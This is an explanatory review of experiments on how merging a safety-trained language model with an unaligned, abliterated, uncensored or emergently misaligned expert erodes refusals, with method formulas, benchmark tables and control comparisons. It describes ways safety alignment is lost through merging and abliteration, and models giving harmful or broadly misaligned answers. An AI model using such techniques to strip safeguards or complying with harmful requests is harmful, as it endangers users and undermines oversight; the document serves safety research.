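# How one unaligned fine-tune affects the safety of a merged language model: the experimental evidence

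## What is a merged language model, and what makes one of its parts unaligned?

A merged language model is a model whose weights are computed from the weights of several other models, without further training. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model uses to turn its input into its output. A language model with 7 billion parameters is stored as a list of 7 billion numbers, and two models with the same architecture have lists of equal length whose entries match one to one. Averaging the two lists entry by entry gives a third list, which is also a model and can be run in the same way.

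People merge language models to combine the skills of several specialists. Merging a chemistry model with a mathematics model, for example, can produce a model that is good at both. The literature calls the models that go into a merge "experts". Experts can differ in subject and also in whether they refuse to help with a burglary or a poisoning. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed was the first evaluation of alignment in merged models.

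### Where refusals come from

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the network to predict the next word, and the resulting model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller dataset, which changes the pre-trained weights slightly. Fine-tuning on instructions with good answers produces an instruction-tuned model, and fine-tuning on medical questions produces a medical one.

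Safety training is also fine-tuning. Hammoud and colleagues describe how developers typically train the model on unsafe prompts paired with refusals, such as "I am sorry, but I cannot help". They define safety alignment broadly, as the ability to give responses that are safe, ethical and consistent with human values, but measure only how often the model gives a safe answer to a harmful request. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry and grammar, so any operation that changes those weights can weaken it, intentionally or not.

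### Why people merge models

Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, give several practical reasons for merging models. Separate models for separate tasks need separate storage and deployment. Training a model from scratch is expensive, and fine-tuning an existing one further can make it lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Aligning a model also takes extensive human preference data, which most teams cannot get. A team with a good medical model and no such data might well merge it with somebody else's safety-trained chat model and hope that the result inherits the chat model's refusals.

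A merged model also takes no more compute to run than any one of its experts, whereas an ensemble runs several models and combines their predictions, as Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. Merging itself takes little compute. MergeKit, the open-source library that Goddard and colleagues built at the company Arcee, reads a short configuration file and loads only the pieces of the models that each step needs, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Its users have made thousands of merges, and according to Hammoud and colleagues, they widely upload them to Hugging Face, a public repository of open models, without considering safety.

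One example in *Arcee's MergeKit* combines a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Both descend from the same pre-trained Llama 2. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, the chat model scored 35.9, Meditron scored 38.4, and a merge of the two by the SLERP method, explained below, scored 39.2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the chat model scored 46.37, Meditron 33.06, and the SLERP merge 47.97. A merge by another method, DARE-TIES, scored lower than Meditron on the medical questions and lower than the chat model on MMLU. All six benchmarks in the comparison test knowledge or reasoning. None counts refusals, so the results don't show whether the chat model's safety training survived the merge.

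Merging works well only between close relatives. The experts must share an architecture, or their weights would not line up, and in practice they should also descend from the same pre-trained model. Two networks trained from different random starting points can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging then mixes units that have nothing to do with each other. Fine-tunes of one ancestor keep its order. They also stay near each other, which limits the damage. For two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Song and Zheng give a standard bound on what plain averaging costs:

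$$\mathcal{L}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) \le \tfrac{L}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error, and the constant $L$ limits how sharply the loss can curve. If the experts lie close together, the averaged model's loss is at most slightly higher than the mean of their losses. That is reassuring when both experts perform a task well, but much less so for refusals. If one expert refuses and the other complies, their mean performance is already mediocre, and the bound allows the merged model to be that poor or slightly worse.

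MergeKit can also stack layers from several models into one deeper model, which its users call frankenmerging. This falls outside the definition of a merge given above because the layers keep their original weights.

### Task vectors and task arithmetic

Most merging methods begin with a subtraction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took the weights of a fine-tuned model, subtracted the weights of the pre-trained model behind it, and named the difference a task vector. Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the merge base, the model from which one measures, and $\theta_i$ for expert number $i$. Then

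$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

and task arithmetic adds such vectors back to the merge base, each multiplied by a merging weight $\lambda_i$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

With a single expert, $\lambda = 1$ returns that expert, $\lambda = 0$ returns the merge base, and values in between give models on the straight line between the two. A negative $\lambda$ moves away from the expert, which can be used to suppress a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues chose $\lambda$ on held-out validation data. The method works well for ordinary skills. When they added pairs of task vectors from image-classification models, the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. When they added eight vectors at once, the best merged model kept 91.2%.

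The choice of merge base matters a good deal for safety. If the merge base is a pre-trained model, an aligned chat model enters the merge as one more expert, with its own task vector and its own $\lambda$. Hammoud and colleagues instead made the safety-trained model itself the merge base. In their two-model merges only the domain expert then has a task vector, and for plain task arithmetic the formula collapses to

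$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{aligned}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{expert}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ here adds more of the expert and also removes more of the aligned model, until none of the aligned model is left at $\lambda = 1$. With a pre-trained merge base, one can raise the expert's weight without changing the aligned model's weight. A merging weight of 0.5 is therefore the same treatment in two experiments only if their merge bases are of the same kind.

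### TIES: trim, elect sign, average

Simple addition lets task vectors interfere with each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, traced the interference to two causes. An entry that matters to one expert gets diluted by entries that the other experts changed to no purpose, and entries with opposite signs cancel. TIES handles the two problems in sequence:

1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the $k$% of entries with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero. Yadav and colleagues found, over eleven task-specific models, that the top 20% performed about as well as the whole vector.
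2. Elect a sign. For each parameter, add up the trimmed entries of all experts and take the sign of the total. Size decides and headcount does not, so entries of +3, −1 and −1 elect a plus.
3. Average. Take the mean of only those entries that carry the elected sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply it by $\lambda$ and add it to the merge base.

In symbols, with $\hat\tau_t^p$ for the trimmed entry of expert $t$ at parameter $p$, and $A^p$ for the set of experts whose entry there has the elected sign:

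$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_t \hat\tau_t^p\Big), \qquad \tau_{\text{merged}}^p = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{t \in A^p} \hat\tau_t^p, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\tau_{\text{merged}}$$

For users without validation data, Yadav and colleagues proposed $k = 20$ and $\lambda = 1$ for TIES. For comparison, they ran task arithmetic at its recommended $\lambda = 0.4$. The two $\lambda$ values are not directly comparable, because task arithmetic sums the vectors and TIES averages them.

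When two task vectors have opposite signs at a parameter, TIES keeps the entry with the larger magnitude in full and discards the other, regardless of whether the discarded entry helped to produce a refusal. This sign election has no effect when the aligned model is the merge base and there is only one other expert, as in the two-model merges of Hammoud and colleagues. Their formula then contains only one task vector, so no signs can conflict, and TIES only trims and scales it.

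### DARE and DARE-TIES

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, thin out task vectors by chance instead of by size. Their method, DARE (for "drop and rescale"), sets each entry to zero with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{(1-m)\odot\tau}{1-p}, \qquad m \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $m$ is a random list of ones (drop) and zeros (keep). If $p = 0.9$, an entry of 0.002 becomes 0 with probability 0.9 and 0.02 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is still 0.002. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying inputs by weights and summing, and the expected result of such a step stays the same if the expected weights do. This is the entire theoretical argument, and the method's inventors call it a rough proof. A single random draw still deviates from the expected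 value. The variance of an entry is $\tau^2 p/(1-p)$, or $9\tau^2$ at $p = 0.9$, and the method relies on these errors partly cancelling when the model sums over many entries.

In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, models lost little performance when DARE removed 90% of the changes made by fine-tuning, and the largest model, at 70 billion parameters, tolerated the removal of 99%. When the remaining changes were not rescaled, removing even 30 or 40% did noticeable harm. DARE also works only when the changes are small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moved a weight by no more than 0.002, but continued pre-training on new text could move weights by about 0.03, and there DARE failed. The benchmarks covered instruction following, mathematics, code and language understanding, so they don't show whether refusals would survive the same removal.

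DARE only prepares the task vectors, so another method has to combine them. Task arithmetic adds up the thinned vectors. DARE-TIES first drops entries at random and rescales the rest, then uses TIES to elect signs and average the entries that agree. Merging software usually expresses the thinning as a density, the share of entries kept, which for DARE is $1-p$. In their manual search for good two-model merges, Hammoud and colleagues tried densities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together with merging weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. They reported the combination with the best accuracy in the expert's domain and did not use safety scores to choose it.

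### SLERP, Model Stock and Model Breadcrumbs

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, takes exactly two models and moves from one to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. With $\Omega$ for the angle between the two weight vectors and $\alpha$ for the distance travelled, from 0 to 1, it computes

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2$$

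Averaging two vectors that point in different directions gives a vector shorter than the originals. Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) avoids this shrinkage by following an arc between them instead of a straight line. Song and Zheng report that practitioners mostly apply SLERP layer by layer.

Model Stock also works layer by layer. Jang, Yun and Han (2024) observed that fine-tuned models perform better the closer their weights are to the centre of the region that fine-tuning reaches. Their method approximates that centre from only two fine-tuned models. They tested it on CLIP models, which match images with text, and not on chat models.

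Model Breadcrumbs (Davari and Belilovsky, 2023) is a merging method in the same family as TIES and DARE. It applies sparse masks to the task vectors before combining them, so that one merge can include more experts.

### How an expert comes to be unaligned

An unaligned expert is one that answers many harmful requests when run on its own. Fine-tuning can produce one in several ways, which differ in what they put into the weights.

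The unaligned part is most often a domain model whose developers were not focused on safety. Hammoud and colleagues found that MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and mathematics model, gave safe answers to 64.8% of harmful prompts, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model, to 48.3%. The instruction-tuned models that served as their merge bases, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 91.5% and 97.9%. Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when the training data are harmless, a finding that Hammoud and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Qi and colleagues. A low score does not prove that this happened, because a domain model built directly on a pre-trained model may never have had safety training to lose. Meditron, for instance, starts from the pre-trained Llama 2 rather than its chat version.

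Other models lack refusals by design. Their makers train them on ordinary instructions and answers, leave out the refusals, and call the result uncensored. Such a model learns to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. Hammoud and colleagues used one, Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B, to write harmful questions because a safety-trained model might have declined.

Fine-tuning on harmful material can push a model towards harm, whereas the domain models merely lack something that would hold them back. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model with no safety training, on online comments with high toxicity scores, and the share of toxic outputs rose from 4.8% to 57%. A check of general ability would have missed the change, because perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.6. The researchers'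 aim was to reduce toxicity, and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share of toxic outputs to 0.8%. Their experiment measured abusive text, which is not quite the same as complying with a harmful request.

Experiments on merging mostly use domain models and uncensored models. Their results therefore apply more to models that lack refusals than to models deliberately trained to be harmful, and may not hold for the latter.

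### How researchers measure safety

A refusal benchmark needs a list of harmful prompts and a judge, usually another language model, to label the answers. Hammoud and colleagues used the 1,733 unsafe prompts in the test set of BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Their alignment score, or safe-response rate, is the percentage of answers labeled safe. They equate safe answers with refusals, though a classifier may also label an evasive or garbled answer safe.

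On AdvBench, by contrast, a lower score is safer. It holds 520 prompts that ask for harmful behaviour, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, report the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, which they call the harmful score. HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, comes with its own trained classifier, and its usual result is an attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. SORRY-Bench sorts its requests into many fine-grained categories of harm and usually counts how many the model fulfils. Lower scores are safer on both of these benchmarks too. Some researchers report refusals instead, and then a higher score is safer.

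On one set of prompts with one judge, a safe-response rate of 90% is the same as an attack success rate of 10%, but this conversion doesn't hold across benchmarks. Li and colleagues measured a harmful score of 25.0% for a chat version of Mistral on AdvBench. That would mean 75% safe answers, well below the 91.5% that Hammoud and colleagues found for Mistral-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails. The two studies may have used different releases of Mistral, and their prompts and scoring also differed. Even within one study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* reports 91.5, 91.6 and 91.9 for the same Mistral model in three tables, so differences of that size between two merges should not be treated as meaningful.

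Experts also start from different scores, so a raw score does not tell how much of the available safety a merge has kept. A simple rescaling helps. The share of the safety gap kept is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{merge} - \text{unaligned expert}}{\text{aligned expert} - \text{unaligned expert}}$$

where each term is a score on the same benchmark. Take an invented case in which the aligned expert gives safe answers to 90% of harmful prompts, the unaligned expert to 50% and the merge to 80%. The share is (80 − 50) / (90 − 50), or 0.75: the merge has kept three quarters of the gap. Attack success rates of 10, 50 and 20% give the same 0.75, since the signs above and below the line both change. A value of 1 puts the merge level with the aligned expert and 0 puts it level with the unaligned one. A negative value means that the merge is less safe than its worst part.

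The share is calculated from published scores, and it becomes unreliable when the two experts' scores are nearly equal. A 0.4-point variation in score changes the share by 0.01 when the experts are 40 points apart, but by 0.1 when they are 4 points apart.

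## How much safety does a merge lose when one expert is unaligned?

Hammoud and colleagues merged two pairs of models and one trio. Every merge made without safety data was less safe than its aligned expert, but the size of the loss varied widely. When they used TIES to merge Mistral-7B-Instruct with the science model MAmmoTH-2-7B, safety fell about 70% of the way from Mistral's level to MAmmoTH's. When they used the same method to merge Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-8B, safety fell about 17% of the way from Llama's level to OpenBioLLM's, even though OpenBioLLM was less safe than MAmmoTH.

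### The 2024 measurements

The trio consisted of Mistral, MAmmoTH and WizardMath-1.1-7B, a mathematics model that gave safe answers to 80.0% of the harmful prompts. MAmmoTH scored highest of the three on ARC, a set of science questions, and WizardMath scored highest on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. A good merge would therefore need to keep both strengths as well as Mistral's refusals.

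The researchers chose the merge settings in two ways. The first was the grid search for domain accuracy described above, which covered nine settings per pair for TIES and DARE-TIES and ten for SLERP. The second was EvoMM, an evolutionary algorithm that varied the settings over many rounds and favoured those under which the merged model best reproduced the experts' own answers to domain questions. The table gives the safe-response rates from both methods and the share of the safety gap kept, calculated from those rates. For the trio, a share of 0 means the merged model is as safe as the least safe member, and 1 means it is as safe as the safest.

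| Experts and their safe-response rates (%) | Method | Grid search (%) | Share kept | EvoMM, domain data only (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 91.5, MAmmoTH 64.8 | TIES | 72.7 | 0.30 | 61.6 | −0.12 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.9 | 0.30 | 60.6 | −0.16 |
| | SLERP | 75.1 | 0.39 | 71.9 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 97.9, OpenBioLLM 48.3 | TIES | 89.3 | 0.83 | 79.8 | 0.64 |
| | DARE-TIES | 89.3 | 0.83 | 80.1 | 0.64 |
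| | SLERP | 82.3 | 0.69 | 86.0 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 91.6, WizardMath 80.0, MAmmoTH 65.0 | TIES | 76.5 | 0.43 | 49.1 | −0.60 |
| | DARE-TIES | 72.8 | 0.29 | 48.3 | −0.63 |

With 1,733 prompts, a score near 73% has a sampling error of about two points either way. The Mistral pair's results for TIES and DARE-TIES are therefore effectively the same, but the Llama pair's seven-point difference between TIES and SLERP is too large to attribute to chance. For the Llama pair, TIES and DARE-TIES gave the same safety score and the same accuracy on biology and medicine (74.1%), possibly because the grid search picked a density of 1.0 for both. At that density, the two methods produce the same model from a single task vector.

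### Does one bad model spoil the bunch?

The merges in the table were 9 to 43 points less safe than their aligned expert, so the paper's title holds if that is all it means. If it means that a merge is as unsafe as its least safe expert, the grid-search results contradict it, because all eight of those merges were safer than that expert, by 8 to 41 points. The grid-search merges all scored below the average of their two experts in the Mistral pair (78.2) and above it in the Llama pair (73.1), so a merge's safety isn't simply the average of its experts' safety.

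Adding another imperfectly safe expert did not necessarily make the merge less safe. WizardMath was less safe than Mistral, but adding it to the Mistral–MAmmoTH merge raised the safety score from 72.7% to 76.5% with TIES and left it nearly unchanged with DARE-TIES.

Merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) takes an aligned model that has lost safety through fine-tuning, merges it with its earlier version, and reports a lower attack success rate. In the Llama pair, merging raised OpenBioLLM's share of safe answers from 48.3% to 89.3% and its accuracy on biology and medicine from 71.8% to 74.1%. Whether a developer gains or loses safety by merging therefore depends on whether they would otherwise have used the domain model or the chat model.

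The two pairs also show that an expert's own safety score poorly predicts how much safety the merge loses. Under TIES, the pair with the less safe domain expert lost less, both as a share of the gap and in raw points (8.6 against 18.8).

Hammoud and colleagues did not report which merging weights won the grid search, so it is harder to say why the pairs differ. If the safe-response rate fell linearly as the expert's merging weight rose, the share kept would equal one minus that weight, and weights of about 0.17 and 0.70 would produce shares of 0.83 and 0.30. This is only an illustration, because neither weight was in the grid and TIES can trim the task vector as well as scale it. But the Llama pair might have kept more safety simply because its best merge contained less of the domain expert. The aligned models also differed, and Llama 3's safety training may have been harder to undo.

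Choosing a merge by domain accuracy also left its safety largely to chance. For the Llama pair, grid search reached 74.1% accuracy in biology and medicine with all three methods. So did LM-Cocktail, which sets each model's weight according to how well that model predicts the answers to sample questions. Yet these merges gave safe answers to between 82.3% (SLERP) and 92.6% (LM-Cocktail) of the harmful prompts. Since their accuracy was equal, biomedical skill did not require the ten-point loss in safety. The same paper's merges with safety data, which reached 96%, also support this.

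### Weights chosen on domain data alone

EvoMM without safety data produced the worst results. Its merge was less safe than grid search's in seven of the table's eight comparisons, all except SLERP on the Llama pair. The merged Mistral pair was slightly less safe than MAmmoTH, by three or four points with TIES and DARE-TIES, which is not much more than sampling error. The trio's merges scored 49.1% and 48.3%, about 16 points below the least safe of their three members, and that drop is clearly more than sampling error.

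The search found merges that were less skilled as well as less safe. The Mistral pair under TIES scored 52.0% on science and mathematics questions, compared with 53.7% for the grid-search merge and 53.1% for MAmmoTH alone. The trio also scored lower than its grid-search version on both reasoning tests.

Part of the problem was the questions, which the domain experts had generated along with the answers that the merged model was supposed to reproduce. For the Llama pair with TIES, Hammoud and colleagues repeated the search with 1,000 real questions from the validation sets of biology and medicine benchmarks, still without any refusals or harmful prompts. The safe-response rate rose from 79.8% to 89.7%, about the same as with grid search, and accuracy rose from 73.2% to 73.8%. They did not report the same test for the trio, so it is unknown whether better questions would have helped there.

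The trio and a public seven-model merge in the same paper were each much less safe than their worst member, so that member's missing refusals cannot be the whole explanation. The pairs chosen by grid search give a better estimate of how much safety a merge loses to one unaligned expert, but there are only two of them, tested on one set of prompts with one judge. Their unaligned experts were also ordinary domain models that nobody had deliberately stripped of refusals or trained to do harm.

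### Experts whose refusals were removed on purpose

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) fixed the merging weights and used experts whose refusals had been deliberately removed, neither of which the 2024 study did. Most of these experts were made by abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the internal direction that represents refusal. The merge base was again the aligned model. The researchers gave the merged model each of 400 HarmBench requests once, as written, and counted an answer as harmful only if two separate classifiers both labelled it unsafe. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84% of the 100 answers they labelled by hand.

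The next table shows their results for task arithmetic at a merging weight of 0.6. The scores are attack success rates, so lower is safer. For the three unnamed abliterated experts, the expert's score is the merged model's score at a merging weight of 1, where the merged model is the expert itself.

| Aligned model | Uncensored expert | Aligned model alone (%) | Expert alone (%) | Merge (%) | Share kept |
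|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | abliterated | 17.0 | 53.0 | 30.7 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | abliterated | 19.5 | 60.3 | 46.0 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Orion (fine-tuned) | 19.5 | 63 | 47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Josiefied v2 (abliterated) | 19.5 | 68 | 62 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | abliterated | 48.3 | 65.2 | 59.0 | 0.37 |

The share kept ranges from 0.12 to 0.62 even though the merging weight is the same in every row, so different weights cannot be the only reason merges lose different amounts of safety. Llama also kept more than Mistral, as in the 2024 study, though the releases and experts were different. The Mistral figure is rough because this release already answered nearly half of the harmful requests. That left it only 17 points to lose, and the sampling error with 400 prompts is about five points either way. Llama's advantage over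 Qwen is more certain, although it shrinks to 0.79 against 0.68 at a merging weight of 0.4. The merging method made little difference in this experiment, with plain linear merging, TIES and DARE-TIES giving rates within a few points of these.

The three Qwen merges give the cleanest comparison because they share the same aligned model and merging weight. Orion, whose maker removed the refusals by further training, was slightly more harmful on its own than the first abliterated expert, but their merges were about equally harmful. Josiefied v2 was only five points more harmful than Orion on its own, but its merge was 15 points more harmful than Orion's and kept just an eighth of the gap. Ma and colleagues conclude that the loss follows the expert's own strength. The results are consistent with that direction, but a five-point difference between experts does not easily explain a 15-point difference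 between merges.

An expert's label can also be misleading. An earlier Josiefied release, also published as abliterated, answered 21% of the harmful requests, hardly more than Qwen itself, and merging it into Qwen did not measurably reduce safety. Anyone who assumed from the label that this expert was unaligned would have wrongly concluded that the merge resisted misalignment, because the expert was barely less aligned than Qwen. Testing each expert before the merge avoids this mistake.

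Ma and colleagues also merged uncensored experts into three other models at a weight of 0.6. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 28% for Qwen2.5-14B, from 12% to 42% for Phi-4-mini and from 2% to 14% for Gemma-2-9B. The share kept cannot be calculated without scores for those experts on their own. Across all six aligned models, merging in an uncensored expert at this weight added between 11 and 43 harmful answers per hundred requests, and Josiefied v2 caused the largest increase.

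The loss of safety could not be detected from the mathematics scores. When Qwen was merged with the first abliterated expert, its attack success rate more than doubled, but it solved 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same share as the unmerged Qwen.

### Experts trained to give harmful advice

Some fine-tuned models give harmful answers even to innocent questions, which an abliterated model does not do. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) used public models that others had trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their training was stored in adapters, compact sets of weight changes added to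 an otherwise frozen model. Each merge combined a harmful adapter with a benign adapter of the same size that was trained on an unrelated task, using mixing weights that added up to one.

At equal weights, merges with the bad-medical adapter gave misaligned answers to general questions at about 1% of the adapter's original rate in both model families. The original instruction-tuned models scored zero on this test, so the merges kept about 0.99 of the safety gap.

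Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears in both studies, but the studies tested for different things. With an abliterated expert, it kept 0.79 of the gap at a merging weight of 0.4 and 0.62 at 0.6, well below the 0.99 for bad medical advice at 0.5. Perhaps harm that a model has learned is easier to dilute than refusals are to restore, but the different tests may also explain the contrast. Zhou and Rodolà asked ordinary questions and counted bad answers. They did not test whether the merged model would refuse harmful requests, such as for poisoning instructions. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge's rating fell below a fixed threshold. A modest improvement in many answers could move most of them above the threshold at once and make a gradual change look sudden.

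Merging removed more of the broad misalignment than of the narrow harm the unaligned expert was trained on. When the bad-medical adapter for Qwen had a weight of 0.6 and the benign one 0.4, the merge kept 10% of the bad-medical adapter's broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. The same ordering held with statistical confidence in 22 of 28 comparisons and never reversed. A developer who merges a suspect model into a safe one and checks the result only with general questions could therefore find nothing wrong and release a model that still gives bad medical advice.

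Misalignment from the financial adapters was harder to dilute than misalignment from the medical ones. As a control, Zhou and Rodolà also mixed each harmful adapter with random weight changes of equal size. At the same degree of dilution, the Qwen adapter trained on financial advice kept 87% of its broad misalignment, while the medical adapter kept 38%. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 36%. The near-total recovery with the medical adapter at equal weights therefore does not necessarily generalize to other harmful experts, even within one model family.

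The recovery depended on the other adapter being safe. When the researchers merged the medical adapter with the financial one at equal weights, the result kept 95% of the broad misalignment on Qwen and 92% on Llama. The two adapters had learned different bad advice, but both had become broadly misaligned as a side effect, and merging preserved that shared effect.

### A case in which the refusals won

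One experiment gave nearly the opposite result to the title of the 2024 paper. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. The first learned to refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreak tricks, and refused 88.0% of them. The second learned to label medical prompts with one of four levels of harm, and refused 0.8% of the jailbreak requests. Merging the two at equal weights produced models that refused between 81.1% and 85.3%, depending on the method, so they kept 0.92 to 0.97 of the first version's refusal rate. The merges that Hammoud and colleagues made without safety data kept much less, except for the LM-Cocktail merge of the Llama pair, which kept 0.89.

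The expert that rarely refused was not quite unaligned, however, because it had learned to label harmful prompts rather than carry them out. The researchers also counted refusals, not harmful answers. The experiment does show that a merge can still refuse harmful prompts when one of its experts almost never does. Labelling accuracy fell from the expert's 77.0% to 12.9% or less in the merges. The merges also inherited the refusing expert's excessive caution and refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

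Choudhary and colleagues attribute the outcome to the size of the weight changes. Refusal training had used about 262,000 examples and labelling about 9,000, and the refuser's weights had moved four to five times as far in each layer. When the researchers cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the new refuser turned down 77.0% of the attacks, and the merged models kept a smaller share of its refusals than in the first round. The linear and SLERP merges each refused 58.8% of the attacks (0.76 of the refuser's rate), the TIES merge 69.2% (0.90), and the DARE-TIES merge, which had kept the most refusals in the first round, only 29.2% (0.38).

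The smaller dataset both weakened the refuser and brought its weights closer to the original model, so we can't tell from this experiment which change mattered more. The experiment also covers only one pair of experts, built on a model with 1 billion parameters. But it suggests that knowing how far the weights of MAmmoTH and OpenBioLLM had moved from the models they were merged into would help explain why the Llama pair kept so much more safety than the Mistral pair. Hammoud and colleagues did not report those distances.

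## Is the drop caused by the unaligned expert, by merging itself, or by the scoring?

A merge with one unaligned expert could weaken refusals because it includes part of a model that answers harmful requests, or because its weights are an average that nobody trained. Merging only aligned models separates these causes, since any loss of safety must then come from the merging. Hammoud and colleagues did not run this control. Two later papers did, each as a baseline for an attack, and safety hardly changed in both.

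### Merges of aligned models only

Li and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge a chat model with a second instruction-tuned model in each of three families. The table gives their harmful scores on AdvBench, where lower is safer.

| Family | Chat model (%) | Second model (%) | Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | Tulu 2: 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | Tulu 3: 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | OpenChat 3.5: 21.9 | 24.0 |

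The Llama 2 merge gave fewer harmful answers than either of its parents. The Llama 3 merge gave more than either, but only sixteen against ten for the worse parent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Averaging the two Mistral parents gave a result between theirs, though they hardly count as aligned, since they already answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests. None of these merges lost safety on the scale of the 9 to 43 points that Hammoud and colleagues measured when one expert was unaligned.

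These pairs are a fairly demanding test of merging. Li and colleagues measured the task vectors from the pre-trained model, which has no safety training, so the merged model could get its refusals only from the changes made in two separate training runs. The rest of their paper covers models deliberately built to be safe alone and unsafe when merged, rather than ordinary fine-tunes.

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, ran a larger control. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters separately on each of five harmless datasets of general instructions, code and mathematics. They then merged every pair of fine-tunes from the same model, which gave sixty merges. The average attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.0 for both sizes of Llama 2, 0.01 for Llama 3, 0.03 for Qwen, and 0.04 for DeepSeek and Gemma. They define the rate as a proportion,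 so 0.04 should mean 4%, although their main results list 0.0% for merges of all six models without an attack. On either reading, the merges gave very few harmful answers to direct requests.

This control is a weaker test than it looks. All five fine-tunes came from the same aligned chat model, which was also the merge base, and each was trained for only one epoch, so the merges probably stayed close to a model that refuses. An average of 4% over ten pairs could also include one bad pair, though an average of zero could not.

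A control that uses AdvBench may also miss a small loss of safety, because good chat models give almost no harmful answers to its prompts. Neither paper used the BeaverTails prompts on which Hammoud and colleagues found their losses. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial check on other prompts, where refusal rates were well below 100%. Ten merged pairs drawn from five domain experts refused 84.6% of HarmBench prompts on average, and three merged trios refused 83.2%. On WildGuard, another set of prompts, the averages were 82.1% and 82.4%. Adding a third expert therefore barely changed the refusal rate, but these results only compare merges with each other, so they don't show whether the pairs had already lost some safety.

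Ma and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison by merging several experts into the same Qwen model. The early Josiefied release, which had kept its refusals despite its label, caused no measurable loss of safety, while the other three experts added between 26 and 43 harmful answers per hundred requests. Together with the results for aligned-only pairs, this indicates that the unaligned expert is the main cause of the drop in two-model merges. Merging alone may still lower safety by a point or two, and none of these experiments was precise enough to rule that out.

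### Merges that are less safe than every member

It is harder to blame an unaligned expert when a merge is less safe than all of its members, as the merge of the trio chosen by EvoMM was. A more striking example is mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a public model that a Hugging Face user made from seven others with DARE. People had downloaded it more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Hammoud and colleagues ran it and its members on their usual prompts, and it gave safe answers to 53.0% of them. Three members scored between 91.9% and 93.0%, one scored 79.2%, and the other three scored 61.8%, 61.8% and 62.3%. The merge was about 24 points below the members' average and nearly nine below the worst member, and even the nine-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

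A merged model can be less safe than every one of its members even if merging creates no new failures, because the members may fail on different prompts and the merge can inherit failures from several of them. If one expert answers questions about fraud but refuses those about drugs, and another does the opposite, a merge that picked up both habits would answer both kinds of question and score below either expert. The three weakest of the seven members of the public merge each gave unsafe answers to about 38% of the prompts, and the merge did so for 47%. It could have reached that figure without mishandling any prompt that all seven members handled safely. The same explanation works for the EvoMM trio only if its members' failures overlapped little.

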